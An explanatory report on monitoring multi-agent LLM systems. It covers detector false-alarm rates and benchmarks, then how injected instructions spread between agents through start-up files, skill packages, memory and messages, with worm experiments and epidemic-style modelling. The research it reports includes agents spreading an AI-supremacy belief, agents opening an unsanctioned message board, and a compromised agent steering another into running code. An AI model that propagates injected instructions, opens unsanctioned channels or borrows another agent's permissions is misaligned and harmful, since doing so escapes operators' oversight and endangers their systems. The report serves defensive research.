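People tend to overlook the base rate when they estimate such probabilities, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small office network that produces a million audit records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. If the detector judges records in groups of ten, it examines 100,000 groups a day, and two of them are intrusions. Even if it catches both, its false positive rate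 must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. He took studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants to suggest that most people would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. All the anomaly detectors he reviewed had published false positive rates at least ten times his target, though some systems that looked for known signs of attack came close to it.

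Results for AI agents look much the same after this correction. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a fairly high AUROC of 0.879. With the alarm threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts are real when 2% of sessions are attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% are. Naagarajan and Streif measured a precision of 97% to 99% for their failure detector, but 144 of the 165 runs in that test were failures. They calculate that with a true positive rate of 63% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did.

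Precision depends on the kind of harmless sessions as well as their number. At a 2% attack rate, the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, the 7.6% given above when some were easy to mistake for attacks, and 3.9% when all of them were. A company whose agents test its own security has many sessions that look like attacks, so it should expect more false alarms than a shop using the same product.

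A false positive rate also means little without its unit, such as tool calls or sessions. If a watchdog wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls, and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99¹² = 11% of harmless 12-call sessions. For the company with 100,000 sessions a day, that is about 11,000 sessions with false alarms, compared with 1,000 if the 1% rate were per session.

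### What a second review changes

A second reviewer, such as a stronger language model, can remove most false alarms before they reach a person. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real problems it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. Of the company's 1,009 alarms, it passes on about 8 real ones and 50 false ones, which raises precision from 0.9% to 14%. If each alarm takes a person five minutes, the daily work falls from 84 hours to about 5.

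However, the overall true positive rate falls from 90% to 81%, so the company misses about two harmful sessions a day instead of one.

The 5% is probably optimistic, because the second reviewer sees only the thousand sessions that already looked suspicious, and those are the hardest to clear. If it wrongly confirms 30% of them, 300 false alarms remain and precision is only 2.6%. A company should therefore measure the second reviewer on the first stage's actual alarms, since a test on randomly chosen sessions would make it look more accurate than it is.

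The reviewer may also need more than the trace. An agent's network scan looks the same in the trace whether or not a manager ordered it, so the reviewer has to see the order itself.

The company can also set the threshold by the number of alerts its staff can handle, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend. If they can review 50 alerts a day, a single-stage detector can have a false positive rate of at most about 0.05%. The company can then measure what share of attacks the detector catches at that rate, which may be far below 90%.

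### MAADBench

Published scores are hard to compare because each team tests its detector on its own data. MAADBench, which Ma and colleagues released in September 2026, compares 25 detectors on the same test. Its anomalies are agents' own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool, rather than attacks. It is the broadest comparison of these methods so far, but it measures only how well they detect that something has gone wrong in a multi-agent system.

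Ma and colleagues wanted a test that would not go out of date. Models may learn the answers to public tasks in training, and old traces stop being representative when new models make different mistakes. Labelling new traces by hand is expensive. For an earlier collection called TRAIL, people spent about 115 minutes on each trace, which Ma and colleagues say cost $38.

A program generates escape rooms with up to four puzzles each. In one example, a note on the floor contains two short computer programs and a hint that points to a thermometer. The agents must run the programs, convert the result to the right unit and add it to the thermometer's reading of 88 °C. They should ignore another note, whose program has a syntax error, and a second thermometer, which reads −218 °C in a comfortable room. One agent observes the room, another solves the clue and a third updates the instrument. In the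 hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can lock the instrument that another needs, so a planning agent has to find a workable order. One of these rooms has only two workable orders.

The program builds the room, so it has the correct answer to every step and can label each action as right or wrong without a human or a language model to judge it. To refresh the benchmark for a new model, a researcher reruns the agents with that model, which produces new labelled traces. The program can also generate up to about 10³⁷ new rooms. Ma and colleagues produced 5,200 labelled traces with five models for $394.

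The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 never made a planning error but picked the right clue only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 picked the right clue 98% of the time but planned correctly in only 66% of cases. A detector trained on one model's mistakes may therefore miss the new model's mistakes after an upgrade.

Ma and colleagues trained the detectors on four-fifths of a set of 17,180 actions and tested them on the rest. About 20% of the actions were anomalies. The detectors fall into four groups by the labels they received. The table gives the best AUROC in each group and one other result for comparison. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

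| Labels used in training | Best detector | AUROC | Another detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model | 0.60 | Isolation Forest, a standard statistical method | 0.54 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, a graph autoencoder | 0.70 | BlindGuard | 0.42 |
| A few labelled anomalies | DeepSAD, a neural network | 0.80 | G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| All labels | XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.88 | G-Safeguard | 0.83 |

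BlindGuard did worse than guessing, although its developers measured at least 0.60 on attacks, possibly because it looks for the agent that differs from the group. In an escape room, the agents already differ because each has a different job, and an agent that makes an arithmetic error still writes much as it usually does.

Even the best detectors would be hard to use. Random Forest, which also combines decision trees, had the highest F1 score, 0.59. Its published scores imply that it catches about 59% of bad actions and flags about 8% of good ones. If one action in a hundred were bad, instead of one in five, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Ma and colleagues also helped every detector by setting its threshold from the number of anomalies in the test set, which would be unknown in a working system.

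Language models were poor value as detectors. Ma and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, and the best scored 0.63 after seeing three normal and three abnormal examples. The models cost about a hundred times as much to run as the conventional detectors, and the largest model's AUROC varied by up to 0.38 depending on which model had produced the traces. A larger commercial model might do better, but Ma and colleagues did not test one.

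The detectors did worst on planning errors, which a defender most needs to catch. The average AUROC for these errors was 0.51, so the detectors as a group could hardly tell a bad plan from a good one. A bad plan can look sensible until the room becomes impossible to solve several moves later.

The detectors also often missed the first error in a chain. When several actions in a puzzle went wrong, they caught an average of 29% of first errors, 47% of middle errors and 29% of last errors. With full labels, G-Safeguard caught 68% of last errors but only 17% of first ones. An alarm on a later error can still limit the damage, but by then other agents have already used the false result. Investigators may also blame the wrong agent.

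A company that only checks whether the job succeeded will also miss some of these errors. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the anomalies occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve.

MAADBench does not test detectors on new models or workflows. All five models appeared in both the training and the test data, and the agents always followed the same workflow. Scores could be even lower for a model or workflow missing from the training data. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that detectors trained on old traces may get worse as models change. Because the benchmark can produce new traces cheaply, someone could test this by training a detector on traces from four of the models and testing it on traces from the fifth.

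### Snowflake's reviews of its own detector

Real use produces different false alarms from an escape room. In October 2026, Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, published results from a detector that it had run on a fixed set of internal data. The detector reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions and looks mainly for people who use agents to attack computer systems. Snowflake's reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions:

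| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was at least 3.4%, and would be 8.0% (49/610) if every candidate and unresolved case turned out to be real. Most false alarms were legitimate jobs that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and repairs to broken environments. Snowflake found that knowing the agent's technique and the detector's confidence was no substitute for knowing who had authorised the work.

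These figures cannot give a miss rate, because the 610 reviews covered only sessions that the detector had flagged. The 21 harmful sessions it caught could be all there were, or 21 out of 100 if it missed another 79. The figures cannot give a false positive rate either, because Snowflake didn't publish the number of harmless sessions that passed without an alarm. Snowflake warns that the detector selected the cases and that the results do not measure accuracy in production.

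The October post also gives an accuracy of 98.2% for fast models, but not the data behind it. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure for rare events. In the company with 10 harmful sessions among 100,000, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

A later version of Snowflake's post describes a two-stage engine and reports different tests. A light model screens every sequence of agent actions, and a stronger model reviews the suspicious ones with added context, such as the user's role and permitted work. Snowflake first ran the engine for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from security testers authorised to attack systems. It initially detected risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account.

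That was the right outcome for authorised testers, and it suggests that context can remove many of the false alarms in the October review. It doesn't show whether the engine would catch unauthorised attacks, because an engine that treated all activity from testers' accounts as safe would have produced the same result. Such an engine would miss an attacker who had taken over a tester's account.

In a second trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the engine flagged three people. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had ended a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by development work that looked like network mapping. One in three is a much better ratio than the October review's 21 in 610, but three cases are too few to estimate precision, and the October review counted sessions rather than people.

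Snowflake did check for misses in this trial. Three language models independently reviewed every trace, including those the engine had passed as harmless, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to search thousands of traces, but it cannot find an attack that all three models classify as harmless. Snowflake did not publish how many misses it found.

The company now runs the engine on about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2%, or fewer than 36 a day, which a small team could review. The number of correct flags is unknown, as is the number of problems in the trajectories it didn't flag.

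### Are agents easier to predict than networks?

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had written so many papers on using machine learning to detect network intrusions while companies used so little of it. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to those it has seen before. A spam filter works well because it learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and has to treat whatever doesn't fit as suspicious. That is reasonable in a closed setting, where the examples cover nearly everything normal, but users of a large network keep doing new and harmless things.

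Sommer and Paxson gave several further reasons. Errors do more harm in security than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods. Detectors flag unusual activity, but analysts must work out whether it is harmful. Researchers lack good public data for tests, and attackers adapt. Sommer and Paxson did not reject the method, but they advised researchers to keep the task narrow, define the threat precisely and find out why a detector gives the results it does.

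A narrow agent looks like the setting they had in mind. The shop's support agent has four tools, one owner and one job, and its trace contains the customer's request as well as the agent's actions. An analyst who sees an odd refund can read the complaint behind it, which helps in judging whether the refund is harmful or just unusual. TraceAegis, the system that learns rules from tool calls, caught every unfamiliar path in its tests on two agents with fixed workflows. The shop can also make its agent more predictable by removing tools, while a university's network operator has much less power to limit what users do.

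But narrow agents are predictable mainly in which actions they take, not in what they read and write. Customers can put anything in a ticket, and the agent's replies vary accordingly. The agents in MAADBench followed a fixed workflow, about as closed as a multi-agent system can be, yet the best detector trained only on normal actions scored 0.70. The agents acted in the right order but made mistakes in their answers.

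General coding agents are closer to the networks Sommer and Paxson describe. Engineers constantly give them new jobs, and some legitimate jobs look just like attacks. Such jobs caused 561 of Snowflake's 610 alarms. Declared rules and records of what the user authorised are therefore more useful for these agents than learned baselines.

### What security teams report

Few companies publish figures like Snowflake's, so one of the only sources on wider practice is a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security products. The survey, published in November 2026, covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Yet 87% said their teams had mostly or comprehensively put behavioural baselines into operation.

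Other survey answers conflict too. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half of respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at building and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as service accounts and agents, than from people. Yet 76.2% had baselines for users' sign-ins, while only about half had baselines for agents.

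The survey's wording may explain some of this. The 87% covers baselines for any user or system, so it could include a company that models its employees' logins well but doesn't model its agents at all. "Non-human identities" also include service accounts that run the same backup every night, which are far easier to predict than an agent. Respondents rated their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers against detection records. The figures are better evidence that teams are unsure about agents than of how many teams can detect a hijacked one.

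Patricia Titus, a field chief information security officer at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many organisations don't know which agents they have or who is responsible for them. This could make baselines hard to set, since a team can't define normal behaviour for an agent it doesn't know exists. Short-lived agents are also hard to identify. A security chief at a software company described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it.

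Just over half of respondents said they typically need at least four hours to investigate and repair an anomaly after detecting it. This figure covers all behavioural anomalies, not only those involving agents. If a watchdog with a precision of 1% pauses agents for that long, 99% of the pauses will interrupt honest work. Respondents said the most common obstacles to wider use of baselines were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity.

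### What a convincing test would report

A good test includes attacks and systems that the detector's developers did not use in training. Axelsson reviewed an evaluation run for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. False alarms did not rise, but he suspected this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same. A test for agents should therefore hold back new kinds of honest work from training, as well as new attacks. For the shop, that might mean training on ordinary weeks and testing on the week of a product recall.

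The tester should also fix the alarm threshold before the test, then state precision at a realistic base rate and describe the harmless sessions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors meant to predict harmful behaviour, calculates precision at a chosen base rate with the formula given earlier. It also reports the false negative rate, the share of harmful cases missed. To represent a low attack rate, a test can keep all its attacks and give them less weight in the calculation, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* does. An earlier version discarded most of the attacks to reach the target rate, which made the margin of error for one detector about two and a half times as wide.

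Showing that a detector has a very low false positive rate takes a very large test. If a detector raises no false alarms in n harmless sessions, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a clean result on 300 sessions, the rate could therefore still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day at the company with 100,000 daily sessions. To support Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Companies with busy agents have that many sessions, but most academic benchmarks do not.

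Misses are harder to count because nobody knows which unflagged sessions are harmful. Even a large random sample can leave many misses undetected. If the company reads 3,000 unflagged sessions and finds nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of all unflagged sessions could still be harmful, which is about 100 a day. Planting known attacks is more efficient. If staff run 100 harmless imitations of attacks and the detector catches 90, its true positive rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The result doesn't carry over to attacks that the staff did not think of, so the company should also check whether the detector flagged each real incident, however it came to light.

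Finally, a test should report how much an agent did before the alarm. Snowflake gives a response time of under a second for its fast models, but that is only the time a model takes to answer. The agent may have been misbehaving for an hour before the model was asked to check it. Suppose two detectors both catch the hijacked support agent as it requests forty false refunds of £30, the first at the third refund and the second at the thirty-eighth. They have the same true positive rate, but the shop loses up to £90 with the first detector and up to £1,140 with the second.

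## How do instructions spread between agents, and how fast must they be caught?

When one agent is hijacked, a late alarm costs the shop more refunds. If that agent can pass on the injected instructions, a late alarm also means more hijacked agents. How many more depends on the routes between agents, how often agents that receive the injected instructions obey them, and how long the spread continues before someone stops it.

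### Six propagation paths

Text from a stranger becomes an instruction when a model reads it and acts on it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes the dangerous sequence as a write, a later read and then a risky action. The steps can be days apart. Text that only an ordinary program reads, for example to check a file's format, remains data.

| Path | What turns data into an instruction | Does it survive a restart? |
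|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The receiving model reads it alongside its own orders | Only if the agent saves it |
| Shared document or retrieval store | An agent opens the document, or a search returns it | Yes, but it has no effect until a model reads it again |
| Long-term memory | The system adds the memory to a later session | Yes, for as long as the system keeps retrieving it |
| Start-up configuration file | The platform loads it as the agent's standing orders | Yes, and it takes effect at every start |
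| Tool description or package | The model reads the description, or follows the package's set-up steps | Yes, while the tool is installed |
| Shared credential | Nothing has to: the key gives access to whoever holds it | Yes, until it expires or someone revokes it |

A retrieval store is a database that a system searches for passages relevant to the agent's current task. A harmful passage can stay there unused for months until a customer asks about a related subject. A start-up file is more dangerous because the platform loads it every time the agent starts, whatever the task.

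In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents that had saved the spreading text in their start-up file compromised the next agent in 55% of attempts. Agents that had saved it in another file succeeded in 17%, mostly because they didn't bring it up in their next session. Zha and Wang found 31 places in three open-source agent frameworks where text could persist and the platform would later feed it to the model. In 26 of them, the text arrived as part of the current request, and in the other five it arrived as standing orders. Agents obeyed text in the current request more often, although Zha and Wang give no rates.

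Tool packages can carry instructions between agents that never exchange messages. On some platforms, an agent can install a "skill" from a public marketplace, whose set-up steps may include changing the agent's own start-up file. Code repositories can also carry instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which instructions persisted in repositories and spread between coding assistants.

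Passing credentials between agents spreads access rather than instructions, but one agent can also use another's permissions without receiving its credentials. In one of Zha and Wang's tests, a compromised agent that could only use files and send messages wrote to an agent that could run code. The second agent carried out the attacker's instructions with its own permissions.

Agents may also open a communication path that nobody designed, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 with an unsanctioned message board. Conventional computer worms, which spread by breaking into machines, are a separate threat. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tests such a worm, with a language model planning the break-ins. The attacker uses the model as a tool rather than hijacking it with text.

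### The first experiments

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed in *Here Comes The AI Worm* that instructions could copy themselves from one AI application to another. They built an email assistant that stored incoming messages and retrieved them when it wrote new ones. If it retrieved a message containing harmful instructions, it could copy them into its own email, and the recipient's assistant would then store them too. They named the worm Morris-II after the internet worm of 1988.

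The test used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The worm compromised one new assistant for about every five emails generated. At that rate, an assistant that sent twenty emails to different people would compromise about four others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the one-in-five rate came from one configuration.

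*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested direct messages instead. In the first experiment, one agent read an outside document and the others refined its output in turn. Attacks succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation than when all agents shared the full history. With partial histories, a single agent that ignored the malicious instructions could stop them from spreading further.

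The second experiment placed 10 to 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o, in a simulated town. They talked in random pairs, and one agent was compromised at the start. The instructions reached everyone after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. Each agent met only one other per turn, so the number compromised could at most double each turn. Even perfect spread would have taken four turns in the town of 10 and five in the town of 20.

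This spread depended on the agents' memory. Before each conversation, the system retrieved the three memories that scored highest for importance, recency and relevance. When the injected text had an importance rating of 10 out of 10, it spread throughout the town. When it had a normal rating of about 2, the system stopped retrieving it and it stopped spreading after three turns.

### Spread through start-up files

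The 2024 experiments used applications the researchers had built themselves. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active agents. They ran the tests on an isolated network, using five models and three routes: a web page, a skill package and a direct message. They ran 50 trials for each combination of model, route and type of harmful action, for a total of 2,250.

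A trial succeeded only if the receiving agent saved the instructions in its start-up file, carried them out after a restart and included them in a later reply to others. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
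| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron were fairly cautious about messages and web pages but trusted packages almost completely. A company that tested such a model only with hostile messages would greatly overestimate its resistance to attack.

Restarting the agents did not remove the instructions, which were still in the start-up file after five restarts in all 90 further runs. The agents carried them out after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the instructions spread from the first agent, stopping each chain after five hops. The average chain reached 4.8 hops through packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Packages and web pages deliver an exact copy each time, whereas an agent that writes out the instructions itself may weaken them.

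Some agents spread the instructions without carrying them out. Kimi-K2.5 saved them in 65% of trials and passed them on in 55%, but performed the harmful action in only 48%, because it often refused the command at start-up. A watchdog that checks only for harmful commands would miss these agents.

Zhang and colleagues then adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, and it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5. The success rate for packages on OpenClaw with the same model was 91%. Part of the difference is that Hermes loads only a short summary of each package at start-up, so the agent has to open the package to read the rest.

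Zha and Wang found in tests that instructions spread across three hops, both within each of three frameworks and between different frameworks, without any human action after the first message. They have withheld the frameworks' names while the developers fix the problems.

### Which models resisted

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared more of the leading models. In one experiment, six coding agents shared a project, and one of them began with an ideology and tried to spread it by message. A belief in the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily.

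In a second experiment, agents met in pairs. The system erased the conversation after each meeting, so only saved files could carry the instructions to the next one. The instructions were to take an action that was harmless in some versions and destructive in others. The share of agents compromised fell slightly at the second hop, then stayed about the same.

Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first agent, whose start-up file the researchers had altered, deleted the instructions and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its start-up file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, although both had rejected the harmful ideology. A model's resistance to one kind of content therefore poorly predicts its resistance to another.

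The researchers optimised the texts on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which may make other models look safer than they are. They also tried to develop texts specifically for Sonnet 4.6 and failed, even with harmless actions. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Agents with nothing to do were easier to compromise than agents with a coding task, mainly because busy agents often failed to pass the instructions on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the start-up file made agents almost immune.

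Zha and Wang tested only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small and older. They report that both models complied every time, but don't give the number of trials. Their conclusion that the framework's design matters more than the model is hard to reconcile with Sonnet 4.6's immunity.

### Laboratory spread and public networks

All the successful spread described so far happened on machines the researchers controlled. The closest thing to a real-world test is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined its activity and found several attempts to launch self-spreading instructions, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

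The researchers also built a local imitation of Moltbook and tried to spread instructions through its posts. The method that had worked in direct conversation failed there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instructions. They achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a script that rewrote the agent's start-up file directly.

Zhang and colleagues expect instructions to spread more slowly in real use of OpenClaw than in their tests, because other messages compete for the agent's attention, people may notice an odd request to change a configuration file, some owners tighten the default settings, and some messaging services shorten or filter messages.

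The failed outbreaks on Moltbook are reassuring about similar public networks. They are weaker evidence about a company's internal agents, which have more reason to trust one another and whose problems may never become public.

### The reproduction number

A simple branching model, like those used for infectious diseases, links these measurements to detection delay. The reproduction number R is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. If each compromised agent contacts c others in a round, and each contact has a chance p of being compromised, then

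R = c × p

Suppose c is 5 and p is 0.4, the overall success rate for Kimi-K2.5. R is then 2. The first agent compromises two others, they compromise four, and so on. After n rounds, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (R − 1)

For six rounds, this is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 agents. If a round takes ten minutes, the shop reaches that total when detection takes an hour. For Minimax-M2.5, whose success rate was 84%, R is 4.2 and the total after an hour would be about 7,200.

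If each agent contacts only two others, R falls to 0.8. Each generation is then smaller than the last, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, even if nobody notices the spread.

An instruction tends to keep spreading when each compromised agent passes it to more than one other agent on average (R > 1). This happens when agents have more than 1/p contacts, where p is the chance that the instruction succeeds at each contact. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a 55% success rate for instructions in the start-up file, so two contacts are enough. At the 17% rate for instructions in other files, it takes six.

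These totals are averages. When R is 2, the first agent still has a 0.6⁵ = 8% chance of compromising none of its five contacts, and about 11% of outbreaks die out by themselves.

The length of a round matters as much as R. Zha and Wang found that the pace of spread depended mainly on how often the platform woke its agents to check for work. If the platform wakes them every half hour instead of every ten minutes, an hour contains two rounds instead of six, and with R = 2 the expected total after an hour is 7 agents instead of 127.

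### Faster detection or fewer contacts

The table gives the expected total for different numbers of contacts and detection delays, with p at 0.4 and ten minutes a round.

| Contacts per round | R | Stopped after 30 minutes | Stopped after 1 hour | Stopped after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 15 | 127 | 8,191 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 9 | 43 | 749 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 13 | 48 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

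Faster detection helps most when R is well above 1. With five contacts, cutting the delay from two hours to one prevents about 8,000 compromises, while with two contacts it prevents fewer than one.

Reducing contacts helps most when the defender cannot respond within a few rounds. With an hour's delay, cutting contacts from five to four has about the same effect as stopping the spread 15 minutes sooner. With a two-hour delay, the same cut prevents more than 7,000 compromises. Bringing R below 1 also protects the shop when its watchdog misses the attack, as the detectors in the previous section often did.

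The delay includes the time people take to respond. OpenAI's rules allow an hour for notifying staff and reaching a decision, which is six rounds in this example. Many security teams need four hours or more to deal with an anomaly, which is at least 24 rounds. In that time, an instruction spreading with R = 2 could reach every agent in almost any company.

To keep the total to 15 agents, a shop has to stop the spread before the fourth round ends at 40 minutes if R = 2, or before the second round ends at 20 minutes if R = 4.2. A person could just about meet the first deadline, but the second probably requires the watchdog to cut links automatically.

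As an outbreak grows, the watchdog has more chances to detect it. If the watchdog catches half of all compromised agents and its misses are independent, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of the three agents compromised after the first round, and a 99% chance of catching at least one of the seven compromised after the second. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because every agent carries much the same text.

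### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that all agents are equally susceptible. In practice, a shop might run half its agents on a language model that is immune. If agents contact one another at random, p falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and R from 2 to 1. But if the susceptible agents mostly contact each other, the instruction will spread among them almost as fast as before.

It also assumes that every contact is with a different agent that is still clean. This works at the start of an outbreak but not later, when compromised agents increasingly contact each other. In a shop with 50 agents, for example, the number compromised can't reach 127. In Lee and Tiwari's towns, growth was roughly exponential at first and then levelled off.

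Repeated contact with a clean agent has the opposite effect, because it gives the attacker another chance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the success rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 54% on the first attempt and 78% after up to three. For GLM-5, it rose only from 48% to 56%. An operator who estimates p from single attempts will therefore underestimate R if the agents talk to the same partners repeatedly.

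The third assumption is that neither side adapts. The stable rates in the paired meetings suggest that a constant p can be reasonable for several hops, but the text may change. In some of the ideological tests, the original message faded as agents reworded it, but they kept passing something on. Staff who search only for the original wording could miss later versions. Defenders also adapt, for example by warning the remaining agents, which lowers p.

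The totals of 127 and 5 assume that each agent spreads the instructions for only one round, which is reasonable for a message that disappears when the session ends. An agent with the instructions in its start-up file can keep spreading them every round. If each compromised agent compromises two more per round (R = 2), the total triples every round and reaches 3⁶ = 729 after six rounds.

Cleaning up agents then matters as well as limiting their contacts. If staff clean a share γ of the compromised agents at the end of each round, the number still compromised changes by a factor of

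(1 + R)(1 − γ)

The outbreak shrinks only if this factor is below 1. With R = 2, staff have to clean more than two-thirds of the compromised agents every round. Even with R = 0.8, they have to clean more than 44%.

Zhang and colleagues used the same cleaning and spreading rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each with five contacts per round. When 5% of compromised agents were cleaned each round, the outbreak settled at about 95% or more of all agents, depending on the model. With 50% cleaned, it settled at 37% to 58%. At the average success rate of 63%, still with 50% cleaned, the outbreak died out with one contact per round but persisted with two. A limit of two contacts can therefore contain instructions that vanish with the session, but it will not contain those in a start-up file unless staff also remove them quickly.

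## Which limits on messages, shared storage and memory stop the spread?

An operator has to limit both the messages agents send each other and the text they store and reread, because limiting contacts between agents does not contain the spread of instructions saved in a start-up file. Other defences leave both routes open and try to recognise hostile text as it passes.

### Permitted links

The software that carries messages between agents can keep a list of permitted links and block messages on all others. In the shop, the support agent may write to the refund agent, but the refund agent may not write to anyone. A hijacked agent cannot add a link, because only the shop's staff can edit the list.

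The list keeps instructions away from any agent that has no route from a compromised one, but it doesn't block instructions sent over a permitted link. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two layouts for their six coding agents. The compromised agent could message all five others in the first layout, but only one in the second, and that one could message the remaining four. Far fewer agents adopted the ideology in the second layout, because the agent in the middle rarely passed it on.

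An attacker who prepares for the restricted layout may do better, because these texts were optimised for the open layout. The texts that spread steadily in paired meetings had been optimised to survive two hops.

Each missing link between agents also blocks legitimate messages. During a product recall, the support agent may need to ask the warehouse agent which batches are faulty, but can't do so until a member of staff approves the link.

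Agents can also affect one another through shared data, without sending messages. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives the example of a compromised trading agent that sells heavily and lowers a price. Other agents read the new price and reasonably sell too. Isolating compromised agents cannot stop this, because the agents that react are not compromised. In the shop, a hijacked stock agent might mark every kettle as faulty, and the support agents would then correctly offer refunds. The shop would have to check changes to the stock database, for example by asking a person to confirm any change that affects more than fifty orders.

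### Fixed formats and separate roles

A fixed format limits how much a permitted link can carry. Suppose the support agent can send the refund agent only an eight-digit order number and an amount, in whole pence, of up to £500. There are 10⁸ × 50,000 possible requests, so each carries about 42 bits, roughly as much as five typed characters, which is too little for an instruction. To receive an instruction split across several requests, the refund agent would have to collect and join the pieces, which its task does not require.

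The format still lets false values through, including the forty false refunds, so the shop also needs its cap and its check against the tickets. The format also blocks unusual but honest requests, such as a refund split between two cards. Adding a free-text "notes" field for these would let injected instructions through again.

Of the 15 academic trading systems examined in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 10 pass free text between agents with different roles. The paper recommends that agents treat messages from their peers as data, and that systems label those messages and limit how many other agents each one can reach. Papadopoulos and colleagues, and Lee and Tiwari, also let their agents write free text, so their experiments don't measure how much a fixed format would help.

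Fixed message formats make it possible to separate agents that read untrusted text from agents that can act. For example, one agent can read a ticket and fill in a form without having access to payments, while another makes the payment without reading the ticket. Without a fixed format, a message can still steer the more powerful agent, as it did in Zha and Wang's test.

Separation also takes away context. A refund agent that cannot read the complaint cannot judge whether the refund is reasonable, so something else has to check that.

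### Rate limits

Rate limits slow an outbreak but do not end it. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) simulates spread from one captured node through a network of 16,384 nodes. Each captured node tries to capture its neighbours at every step and never recovers. The table gives the number of steps until 99% of the network is captured.

| Links per node | Every attempt succeeds | One attempt in 20 succeeds |
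|---|---|---|
| 14 at once | 11 | 30 |
| 1 at a time, with a new neighbour each step | 14 | 334 |
| 2 fixed neighbours, in a ring | 8,110 | 162,765 |

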